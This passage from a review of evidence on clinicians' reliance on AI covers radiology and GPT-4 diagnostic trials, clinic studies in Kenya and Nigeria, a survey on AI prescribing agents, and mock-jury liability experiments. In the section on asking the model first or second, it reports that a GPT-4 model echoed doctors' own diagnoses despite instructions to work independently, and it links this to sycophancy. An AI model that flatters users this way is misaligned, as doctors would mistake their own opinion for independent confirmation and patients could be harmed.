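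| Output | Plain diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer of the AI's mistakes when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave the list of five, but no fewer than when it gave only a diagnosis. They also agreed with correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right. If they had relied on checking the reasoning, mistakes in it should have made them agree less. They may instead have judged the diagnosis directly from the images. In these figures, every match with the AI's answer also counts as following it, even when the radiologist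 would have given the same answer without help.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. That one extra correct case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were about 90% accurate with the plain diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. But this restriction removed cases where explanations might have mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. The format may therefore have helped radiologists, but part of its advantage probably came from the model's better diagnoses.

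The list of five diseases could mislead radiologists because it looks complete, so they may stop thinking of others. This shows that giving doctors more information about a tool's output can make them accept more of its mistakes.

### The dispute over accuracy and reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether doctors need explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that explanations matter less than whether careful testing has shown a tool to be accurate on the task doctors will use it for. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly why it works, because experience and trials showed that it does. Theories about why a treatment should work are often incomplete or wrong, and can make people slower to test whether it does. A hospital that insists on explanations may also have to choose a less accurate tool,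 and its patients would suffer more mistakes.

The usual argument for explainable tools is that doctors owe patients an explanation, since patients cannot give informed consent to a treatment if nobody can tell them why the doctor recommends it. *Critical Engagement* (2025) gives a reason that concerns doctors themselves. If a doctor can see why a tool made its recommendation, she can weigh those reasons and keep or revise her judgment for reasons of her own. Over time, this may also make her a better doctor.

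In the earlier example of the old scar, an explanation that pointed to the scar would give the doctor good reason to override the AI, while one that pointed to something she had missed should probably change her mind. She cannot tell from the tool's average accuracy which has happened.

Someone who agrees with London could answer that researchers can go beyond average accuracy and measure how often a tool is right when doctors disagree with it, separately for sharp and blurred images. A doctor could then cite those results to justify following the tool, just as she cites a drug trial. This would work well for common kinds of disagreement but less well for unusual patients, because there may be too few of them to test. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to perform poorly on atypical symptoms and unexpected features in an image, where a doctor would most want an explanation of its output.

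An explanation can help a clinician only if it reflects how the tool reached its output. In the dermatology experiment, a separate language model wrote a justification for each prediction after the network had made it, whether or not the prediction was right. The tool remained as opaque as before, though it may have seemed less so to the participants. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on the explanations that tools commonly provide, but weaker evidence against the value of transparency. To test the value of transparency, researchers would need a tool that lets doctors inspect how it reached its output. They would then have to show that doctors who see this information follow more of the tool's correct output without following more of its mistakes.

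## Doctors using language models for diagnosis and prescribing

An early randomised trial found almost no benefit to doctors from using a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text in reply to text. One might have expected it to help them more than a heat map does, because they can question it. A doctor can describe a patient, get a list of possible diagnoses and ask about any of them, whereas a radiologist cannot ask a clot-detection tool why it flagged a scan. The model's replies may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the doctor can check them against what she knows.

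### The first GPT-4 trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 American doctors recruited in late 2023, 26 of them fully trained and 24 still in training. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT Plus, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4, as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources.

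The cases came from real patients and included the history, examination and test results. Nobody had published them, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers left out very simple and very rare cases and replaced giveaway terms with descriptions, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two graders scored each grid without knowing who had written it. Of the 19 points available, three were for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps.

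Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, with an estimated lead of 16 points over the doctors without it. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2 to 30 points) because it comes from running the model three times on six cases.

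These percentages are shares of the 19 marks available for each case, not of correct diagnoses, and the final diagnosis is worth only two marks. The model's lead of 16 percentage points is about three marks, which a doctor who names the right disease can easily lose by listing few findings against the alternatives. Part of that lead may come from the model filling in the grid more thoroughly than doctors, who spent about nine minutes on each case. Doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of getting the final diagnosis at least partly right, though this could be chance (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0).

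### Why access helped so little

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test any of the explanations offered for its result.

Doctors may have distrusted the model and dismissed correct suggestions. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived used it, so few can have avoided it entirely. But the trial did not record what they thought before they used it, so nobody can calculate RAIR or say how often they rejected a good answer. As in the chest X-ray experiment, no real patient's care depended on the answers, so liability cannot directly explain the result.

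Poor prompting is another possible explanation. The researchers refined the prompt for the model-alone test over several rounds and gave the model each full case and its questions, while the doctors had no training in prompting. A doctor who asked about only one symptom may never have seen the answer that scored 92%. That would be a failure to get good advice rather than under-reliance. Doctors who used such models more than once a month scored five points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored half a point lower. This fits the prompting explanation, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

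The cases may well also have raised GPT-4's score, because doctors had already interviewed and examined the patients, picked out the relevant facts and written them down. The 92% is therefore no guide to how the model would do with a patient in the room. But the doctors with GPT-4 had the same text, so this preparation does not explain why they gained so little from a model that handled the text well.

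The last explanation is anchoring, or sticking too closely to one's first idea. If doctors discount whatever contradicts their first diagnosis, they should do better when they see the model's answer before forming their own.

### Asking the model first or second

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both the prompting and the order in which the doctor and the model analyzed a case. The team included several researchers from the first trial and used the same six cases and scoring. The 70 doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions, so they did not need to know how to prompt it well. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the model's analysis first. The other 43 answered alone, pasted in their answers with the case, and could then revise them. The model was also supposed to compare the two sets of diagnoses and criticize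 each.

| | First trial (medians) | Follow-up (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% if AI came first, 82% if second |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI in either order. The model alone scored no higher than in the first trial, so a better model probably doesn't explain the improvement. The instructions and the comparison may explain it, but the doctors were also more used to such tools. In the follow-up, 39% of doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial.

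The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of those doctors' seven-point gain may come from looking at the case twice. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone, but they scored only 30 of the model's responses, so a gap of several points could still exist.

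The evidence on anchoring is mixed. The three-point advantage of seeing the AI's answer first could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the advantage was 8.9 points and statistically significant, which is consistent with doctors being slower to change their minds after committing to an answer.

However, the model's output also shifted towards the doctors' answers, even though its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of cases where it had received the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A doctor who gives the model her diagnoses when asking for a second opinion may get her own opinion back and take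 it as confirmation. Hospitals could avoid this by giving the model the case without the doctor's answer.

Consulting the model second sometimes made the doctors' answers worse. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

### Whether the gap has closed

In these two trials, the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone shrank from about 16 points to between two and five. In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors received five patient-management cases. According to *AI Consilium*'s (2026) summary, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the available trials and found that people with AI did not consistently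 outperform AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) directly measured how much 46 doctors relied on a language model when answering 736 questions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so they switched to correct advice 64% of the time and to wrong advice 35% of the time. They relied on the model much more than participants in the hotel-review experiment relied on their classifier, and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

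The pattern was different when doctors judged that a citation supported the model's answer. They then switched to correct advice 77% of the time and to wrong advice 65% of the time, compared with 34% and 8% without such a citation. Citations therefore seem to have made doctors agree more with both right and wrong answers, as many of the explanations in the previous section did. Causation may also run the other way, since a doctor who already likes an answer may judge its citation more generously.

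A better model could widen the gap again. Suppose the professional in the opening example, who is right in 80% of cases, has the same RAIR and RSR as these doctors. With an AI that is right in 90% of cases, she makes about 887 correct decisions in 1,000, 13 fewer than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 97% and her reliance stays the same, she makes about 916, which is 54 fewer than the AI alone. Doctors may rely more on a model as it improves, but both GPT-4 trials described above used a model first released in early 2023, so they cannot show whether doctors do.

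### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. The best evidence from real clinics comes from the earlier study of AI Consult's colour-coded ratings at Penda Health in Kenya. In that study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper reports that these results also required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

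Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a newer version of the tool, which used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and in 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was for slightly fewer failures with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were rarer than the team had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

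The officers often did not follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. By the panel's standard, the officers severely under-relied on the advice with real patients. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and it did not establish why officers did not follow it.

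A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to be careful with that standard. In the study, 21 community health workers at two clinics saw 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and provided the treatment. For most patients, the physician also rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

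The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and were pleased with the feedback. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, the health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

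In Nigeria, the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. Following more of the advice would therefore have done little good, so their low rate of acceptance was probably reasonable, whereas in Kenya a low rate looks like under-reliance.

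Abaluck and colleagues explain that a reviewer who has only the notes cannot account for anything the health worker missed or did not record. A language model that reads the same notes has the same limitation, so the two may agree and both be wrong about the patient. The Kenyan panel apparently also worked from records, and may have overstated how often officers should have followed the alerts. The clinics and tools also differed, so the advice in Kenya may simply have been better.

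### An AI agent that prescribes

In these studies a clinician always made the decision. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision, could issue a prescription by itself, and Utah is already testing one for renewals. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe: 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants. Most were from one university-associated hospital system, and 86% of the 136 already used AI at work.

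Few of them wanted such an agent to work without a clinician's approval. No more than about 5% supported it for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. About two-thirds would permit AI prescribing only if the agent stopped and referred a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level.

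Clinicians wanted different information after a referral depending on why the agent was unsure. If several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted a summary of the options with the agent's confidence in each. If the agent's training data included few similar patients, 47% preferred the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, doctors who saw a message in place of an unreliable prediction still missed needed treatments, which suggests that withholding a recommendation may not protect patients as well as clinicians expect.

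The survey then described four cases in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5.

| Agent's confidence | Clinician's part | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None, and not told the confidence | Organisations rated above individuals |
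| High | None, and not told the confidence | AI company rated 0.29 higher than with low confidence |
| Low | Told the confidence, reviewed the case and agreed | Smallest gap between organisations and individuals |
| High | Told the confidence, reviewed the case and agreed | Clinician rated 0.16 lower than with low confidence |

On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four cases. The patient lowered the average for individuals by receiving the lowest rating every time, despite having consented to the use of AI, so the averages do not show that respondents considered the clinician less responsible than the company. For example, if the clinician scored 4, the patient 1 and each organisation 3, organisations would average 3 and individuals 2.5, although the clinician had the highest score. The paper's description of its chart makes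 an exception for the cases that the agent referred to a clinician.

### Less responsibility when the agent was confident

Respondents held the clinician slightly less responsible when the agent had reported high confidence than when it reported low confidence. Low confidence is a warning, so a clinician who approves the prescription anyway is more clearly responsible for the decision. If the agent reports high confidence and is wrong, she can say it misled her, and some of the blame shifts to whoever built or approved it.

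LaRocco and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that clinicians accept more responsibility when transparency lets them make a real judgement. The comparison does not test this, because transparency was the same in both cases. The agent reported its confidence and the clinician reviewed the prescription each time, and only the level of confidence differed. A test of transparency would also include a case in which the clinician reviewed the prescription without knowing the agent's confidence.

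The difference is also small, equivalent to 21 of the 129 respondents lowering their rating by one point and the rest leaving theirs unchanged. The comparison was exploratory, and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. Some respondents may have wondered why a highly confident agent had referred the case at all.

If the effect is real, it could change whether professionals follow the AI. In the earlier cost model, a professional with penalties of 4 for following a wrong AI and 1 for overriding a right one had a threshold of 71%. Suppose a report of high confidence reduces the first penalty to 2. Her threshold falls to 60%, and she would then follow the AI from the opening example, which is right in 69% of disagreements. This helps patients if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. But LaRocco and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident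 agent would give her a reason to approve prescriptions she should stop.

The survey measured opinions about imagined cases, so it cannot show what clinicians would do with a real agent. Respondents could take as long as they liked, whereas a busy clinician might have to review a referred prescription for a patient she has never met. Respondents also knew that the patient had been harmed, which a clinician would not know when deciding. Clinicians also have an interest in how blame is shared. One respondent wrote that if clinicians carried any responsibility, "I would never want to use AI", but such a statement is weak evidence about later behaviour. The ratings are better evidence of what clinicians consider fair, though a court may disagree with them.

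## How jurors blame doctors, and what doctors expect

The prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey rated how much responsibility each party should bear, but in an American malpractice trial, a jury of lay people usually makes that judgement. Courts have decided few cases about AI in medicine, so researchers ask mock jurors, who are members of the public, how they would decide an invented lawsuit. Their answers suggest whether juries would penalise a doctor more for following wrong AI advice or for overriding correct advice. Doctors' beliefs about these penalties matter too, because doctors can respond only to the penalties they expect.

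### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published a mock-jury experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 652 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and whose patient then suffered irreversible brain damage. Another 682 judged a radiologist who had missed lung cancer in a patient who later died.

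The team randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. One version did not mention AI, and in the other four the radiologist had an AI tool that either found the abnormality or, like the radiologist, missed it. Some participants also learned the tool's error rate. The table shows how many sided with the plaintiff, the party suing the radiologist, in the brain-bleed case.

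| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

If the five groups were about the same size, each had some 130 people. Chance is then unlikely to explain the rise from 56% to 73%, but it could easily explain the fall from 56% to 50%. A radiologist who overrules a correct alarm therefore seems to fare worse with jurors than one who never had the tool, while one whose tool made the same mistake seems to gain little or nothing from its agreement. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) gives the 72.9% and 78.7% figures, but they come from the 2025 experiment and are not a second result.

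Bernstein suspects that people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and so see no excuse for disagreeing with it. Participants who learned the tool's error rate were indeed more lenient toward the radiologist, whether the tool had found or missed the abnormality, though perhaps for a different reason in each case.

When the AI missed the bleed, participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong. When it found the bleed, the relevant figure is how often its alarms are false. Measured against the radiologists' own diagnoses, the blood-clot tool described earlier was wrong in about 2% of its all-clears and 16% of its alarms. A juror who hears that only 2% of all-clears are wrong may still trust the tool and conclude that a bleed that both it and the radiologist missed was unusually hard to see. A juror who hears that 16% of alarms are false may stop assuming the tool is always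 right and conclude that a careful radiologist will sometimes reject an alarm.

Jurors may also blame the radiologist for ignoring a warning, whether it came from an AI or a person. A correct alarm gives a doctor a chance to look again, which a doctor working alone does not get, and it shows that the bleed was visible. The experiment did not test a case where a human colleague spotted the bleed, so it cannot show how much of the extra blame is specific to AI.

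### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then tested whether a radiologist can reduce that blame by working differently. The second experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it. All 282 participants read the brain-bleed case in which the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist found no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

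Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the plaintiff in the first experiment when nobody mentioned AI. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the extra blame for overruling the tool, although this compares different groups of people.

The radiologist who read twice put in more effort and also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, and the experiment does not separate the two. If jurors respond to effort, two readings after seeing the AI's flag might protect her just as well. If they care more about independence, a hospital could get some of the benefit from a single reading by hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded her own.

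A second reading takes time, and the breast radiologists at Urbanside spent less than three minutes per patient. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the added reading time against the lower legal risk. The experiment also measured only blame, and a radiologist who reads twice but still misses the bleed has improved her legal position without helping the patient.

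### Standard and unusual treatment

Both of these experiments concerned missed diagnoses. An AI that advises on treatment may recommend something that most doctors would not do. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI takes a legal risk. If they are right, liability would discourage doctors from following an AI in the cases where it could improve most on standard care.

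*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how American adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. In the scenario, used in March 2020, a doctor consulted an AI about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

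In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides whether a doctor was negligent. The table gives the average ratings from both papers, arranged by the dose the patient received.

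| Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a doctor who followed it was rated slightly better than one who kept to standard care, which contradicts the prediction that standard care is the safe choice. A doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care got the worst rating.

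Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order. But in 2023 the AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of its effect in 2020. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from the new sample and slightly different wording. The American participants also saw no clear difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. These results still don't support the idea that jurors punish doctors for following an AI, but the benefit of following one may be much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

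The German doctors were more lenient overall. They rated accepting the AI's advice about equally whether the dose was standard or unusual, and they were hardest on the doctor who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice. Most court-appointed experts probably have more experience of malpractice cases than these participants, who came from four academic hospitals. Still, the results don't suggest that replacing jurors with doctors would make it safer to overrule an AI.

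Neither dosage experiment had a version without AI, so researchers cannot tell whether the gap arises because following the tool protects doctors or because overruling it harms them. The brain-bleed experiment did have one, and most of its gap came from harm to the doctor who overruled a correct alarm.

### Alarms and all-clears

In the model set out earlier, a professional's threshold for following the AI depends on her penalties for following a wrong AI (F) and for overriding a right one (O). The brain-bleed results suggest these penalties differ between alarms and all-clears. If she follows a false alarm, the patient gets a needless follow-up scan and will seldom have grounds to sue, whereas following a false all-clear leaves a bleed untreated.

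Suppose the harm from any wrong decision counts as 1 and losing a lawsuit would cost the radiologist 4. Suppose also that a patient with a missed bleed always sues and one with a false alarm never does. The jurors' verdicts then give these penalties:

| | AI raises an alarm, she sees no bleed | AI gives an all-clear, she suspects a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for following a wrong AI (F) | 0 | 50% × 4 = 2.0 |
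| Penalty for overriding a right AI (O) | 72.9% × 4 = 2.9 | 0 |
| She follows the AI if its chance of being right exceeds | 20% | 75% |

The AI in the opening example is right in 69% of disagreements. If that rate is the same for alarms and all-clears, she follows every alarm and overrides every all-clear. Whether she seems compliant or averse to AI then depends on which of the two an observer looks at.

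Jurors' attitudes to AI contribute little to this difference. If they blamed every missed bleed at the 56% rate they applied without AI, the thresholds would be 24% and 76%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that patients sue over missed disease but not over needless tests, which was just as true before hospitals bought AI. The tool could still affect whether patients sue, since a patient or lawyer may decide to bring a case after seeing a flag in the records. The experiments can't measure that effect because they begin with a lawsuit already under way.

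The 50% figure also comes from a case in which the radiologist saw no bleed herself. Jurors might be harsher on a radiologist who suspected a bleed but dropped the suspicion because the AI found none, particularly if she had written her suspicion down.

Some of the behaviour described earlier fits the prediction. Dr I, in Urbanside's breast department, refused to drop a biopsy just because the tool had marked nothing, and radiologists using the blood-clot tool rejected fewer of its flags over time. The breast radiologists dismissed most of their tool's marks, but that is compatible with a 20% threshold if only a tiny share of those marks were cancers they had missed. The chest X-ray experiment fits less well, because radiologists there lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was near zero. However, they faced no threat of a lawsuit.

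A doctor who follows alarms to protect herself is practicing a form of defensive medicine, which means ordering tests or treatment mainly to guard against a lawsuit. With a threshold of 20%, the radiologist orders a follow-up scan for an alarm that has a one-in-four chance of being right, and three of every four such scans find nothing. Without penalties, her threshold in the model would be 50%. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, says in the Penn State article that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone helps pay for them.

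A doctor who cared only about her patients would still order some of those extra scans on fairly weak alarms, because a missed bleed usually does far more harm than a needless scan. The model treats the two harms as equal, which makes her caution look more self-interested than it is. Measuring defensive medicine requires an estimate of how many scans she would order if nobody could sue, which the mock-jury experiments don't provide.

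### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Participants in all these experiments read a short story and answered alone. In a trial, jurors hear both sides' experts and then deliberate, which might soften or strengthen their first reactions. Tobia and colleagues point out that one expert would probably defend the AI's advice while another criticised it. If the judge allows it, the defence could also call an expert to testify about the tool's error rate, evidence that helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed experiment. Most malpractice claims end in a settlement, but lawyers negotiate with a jury's probable decision in mind, so jurors' views affect more than the few cases that reach them.

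Participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, as in LaRocco and colleagues' survey, whereas a doctor has to consider how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who receives standard advice but is confident that it will injure this patient. Jurors would treat her relatively leniently for following the advice, but she might reduce her legal risk by overruling it, because a patient who recovers has nothing to sue for.

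The cases cover a narrow range of mistakes. None of the mock jurors judged a case in which a radiologist followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy that went wrong, so the zero in the table for that mistake is an assumption. The dosage experiments include doctors who harmed patients by following wrong advice, but participants read that the hospital used the AI routinely. They might be less forgiving of a doctor who followed a general chatbot or a tool that was new to the hospital.

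### The no-win argument

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin drew a bleaker conclusion in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, summarised in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* They argue that hospitals expect doctors both to use AI to reduce mistakes and to recognise when it is wrong, but the tools are often too opaque for doctors to do that reliably. People still see the doctor as in control, so they blame her for whichever mistake follows. According to Bettelheim, the article also reports that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

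The researchers call this a "no-win" position and expect it to cause burnout and further errors. They recommend that hospitals give doctors training and feedback on when to rely on a tool, and that lawmakers clarify who is responsible for its mistakes.

The brain-bleed experiment partly supports the claim that doctors are in a "no-win" position. Even when the AI had also missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the plaintiff, so agreeing with the tool was a poor defence. But that share rose to 73% when the AI had flagged the bleed and the doctor had missed it. If doctors know this, they are under pressure to agree with the AI when it raises an alarm, which the phrase "no-win" obscures.

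The argument also leaves out the benefit of preventing mistakes. Jurors see only the patients who came to harm. If a tool helps a radiologist find ten bleeds she would have missed, but jurors punish her more severely for one alarm she wrongly dismissed, she still faces fewer lawsuits overall. Tobia and colleagues similarly warn hospitals against treating their results as a reason to avoid AI.

### What doctors say they fear

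In surveys, many doctors say they worry about liability, but researchers rarely ask which mistake worries them. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 German doctors, most of them radiologists, in 2021 and early 2022. Liability for errors concerned 82.5% of them, and lack of transparency concerned 75.7%. Most thought doctors should bear at least some responsibility when a diagnosis made with AI was wrong. Respondents could choose more than one responsible party, and 62.7% chose doctors, 57.2% the manufacturer and 36.7% the hospital.

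The researchers later interviewed 13 other doctors. Several wanted to understand the AI's reasoning mainly when it contradicted their own assessment, which suggests that opacity troubles doctors most when they disagree with the AI. One said some colleagues follow an AI too readily, while others contradict it "just to be against the AI". He was describing their habits and did not mention fear of lawsuits.

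*Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 510 people, mostly European doctors, between late January and the end of July 2023. Only 41.6% agreed that responsibilities and liabilities were clear, and about half of those agreed only somewhat. More than two-thirds (68.4%) said they would refuse a decision-support tool if they could not transparently reproduce the rules behind it.

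Yet 94.7% of the same respondents were willing to use AI decision support, and 79.4% would accept a system that adjusted a patient's ventilator automatically. So at least 63% must have said both that they would use AI decision support and that they would refuse opaque tools. They may have had transparent tools in mind when they said they would use AI. But many current tools are opaque, and respondents with experience of AI were less likely to reject tools they could not follow. That experience may have reassured them, or people who mind opacity may have avoided AI.

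British general practitioners were less sure what to expect. Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 1,006 of them in February 2024 about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Asked how using these tools would affect their risk of legal action, 34% expected it to rise, 20% expected no change, 2% expected it to fall and 44% did not know. (The paper's text swaps the first two figures, but its table has them this way round.)

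Two of the doctors feared the penalty that mock jurors impose for overriding an AI. One worried that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". The other expected lawyers to use a chatbot's output against doctors, which would encourage defensive medicine. Other doctors simply asked who would take the blame.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The same policy also covers doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

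### Worried doctors who use AI anyway

Many doctors with these worries still use AI. In the German survey, 32.1% already used it professionally and another 30.7% planned to. Among the anaesthesia and intensive care staff, 36.8% encountered it regularly at work. A fifth of the British general practitioners had used a chatbot for some clinical purpose by early 2024. These figures are old for a technology that changes so fast, and they can't be read as a trend because each survey asked about different tools. LaRocco and colleagues' survey gives a more recent figure of 86%, but most of its respondents worked in one hospital system.

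The British survey allows a closer look, because its researchers report legal expectations separately for users and non-users. From their counts, one can work out how many doctors with each expectation had used a chatbot:

| Expected effect on legal risk | Doctors | Had used a chatbot clinically |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 340 | 19% |
| No change | 201 | 36% |
| Lower | 22 | 59% |
| Don't know | 443 | 13% |

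Doctors who expected more legal risk used chatbots less than those who expected no change, as the liability explanation predicts, but slightly more than those who didn't know what to expect. Uncertainty about the law may put doctors off more than a definite fear does, or doctors who had never tried a chatbot may have had no opinion about the legal risk. Using a chatbot could also have changed doctors' expectations, since a few months without trouble may lead a doctor to think the legal risk is small.

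The respondents may not be typical either. The European anaesthesiology society emailed its survey to almost 39,000 subscribers and advertised it on social media, but only 510 people completed it. Those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to take part.

Requests for legal advice come closer to showing what doctors do about their worries. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends about 95% of Canada's practising doctors, runs a telephone advice line. Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, searched its records from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that 46 of 12,135 advice cases (under 0.4%) concerned AI. Many were about software that writes consultation notes. Doctors asked whether they needed the patient's consent, where the data would be stored and whether a vendor's contract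 would protect them. Diagnostic tools came up less often.

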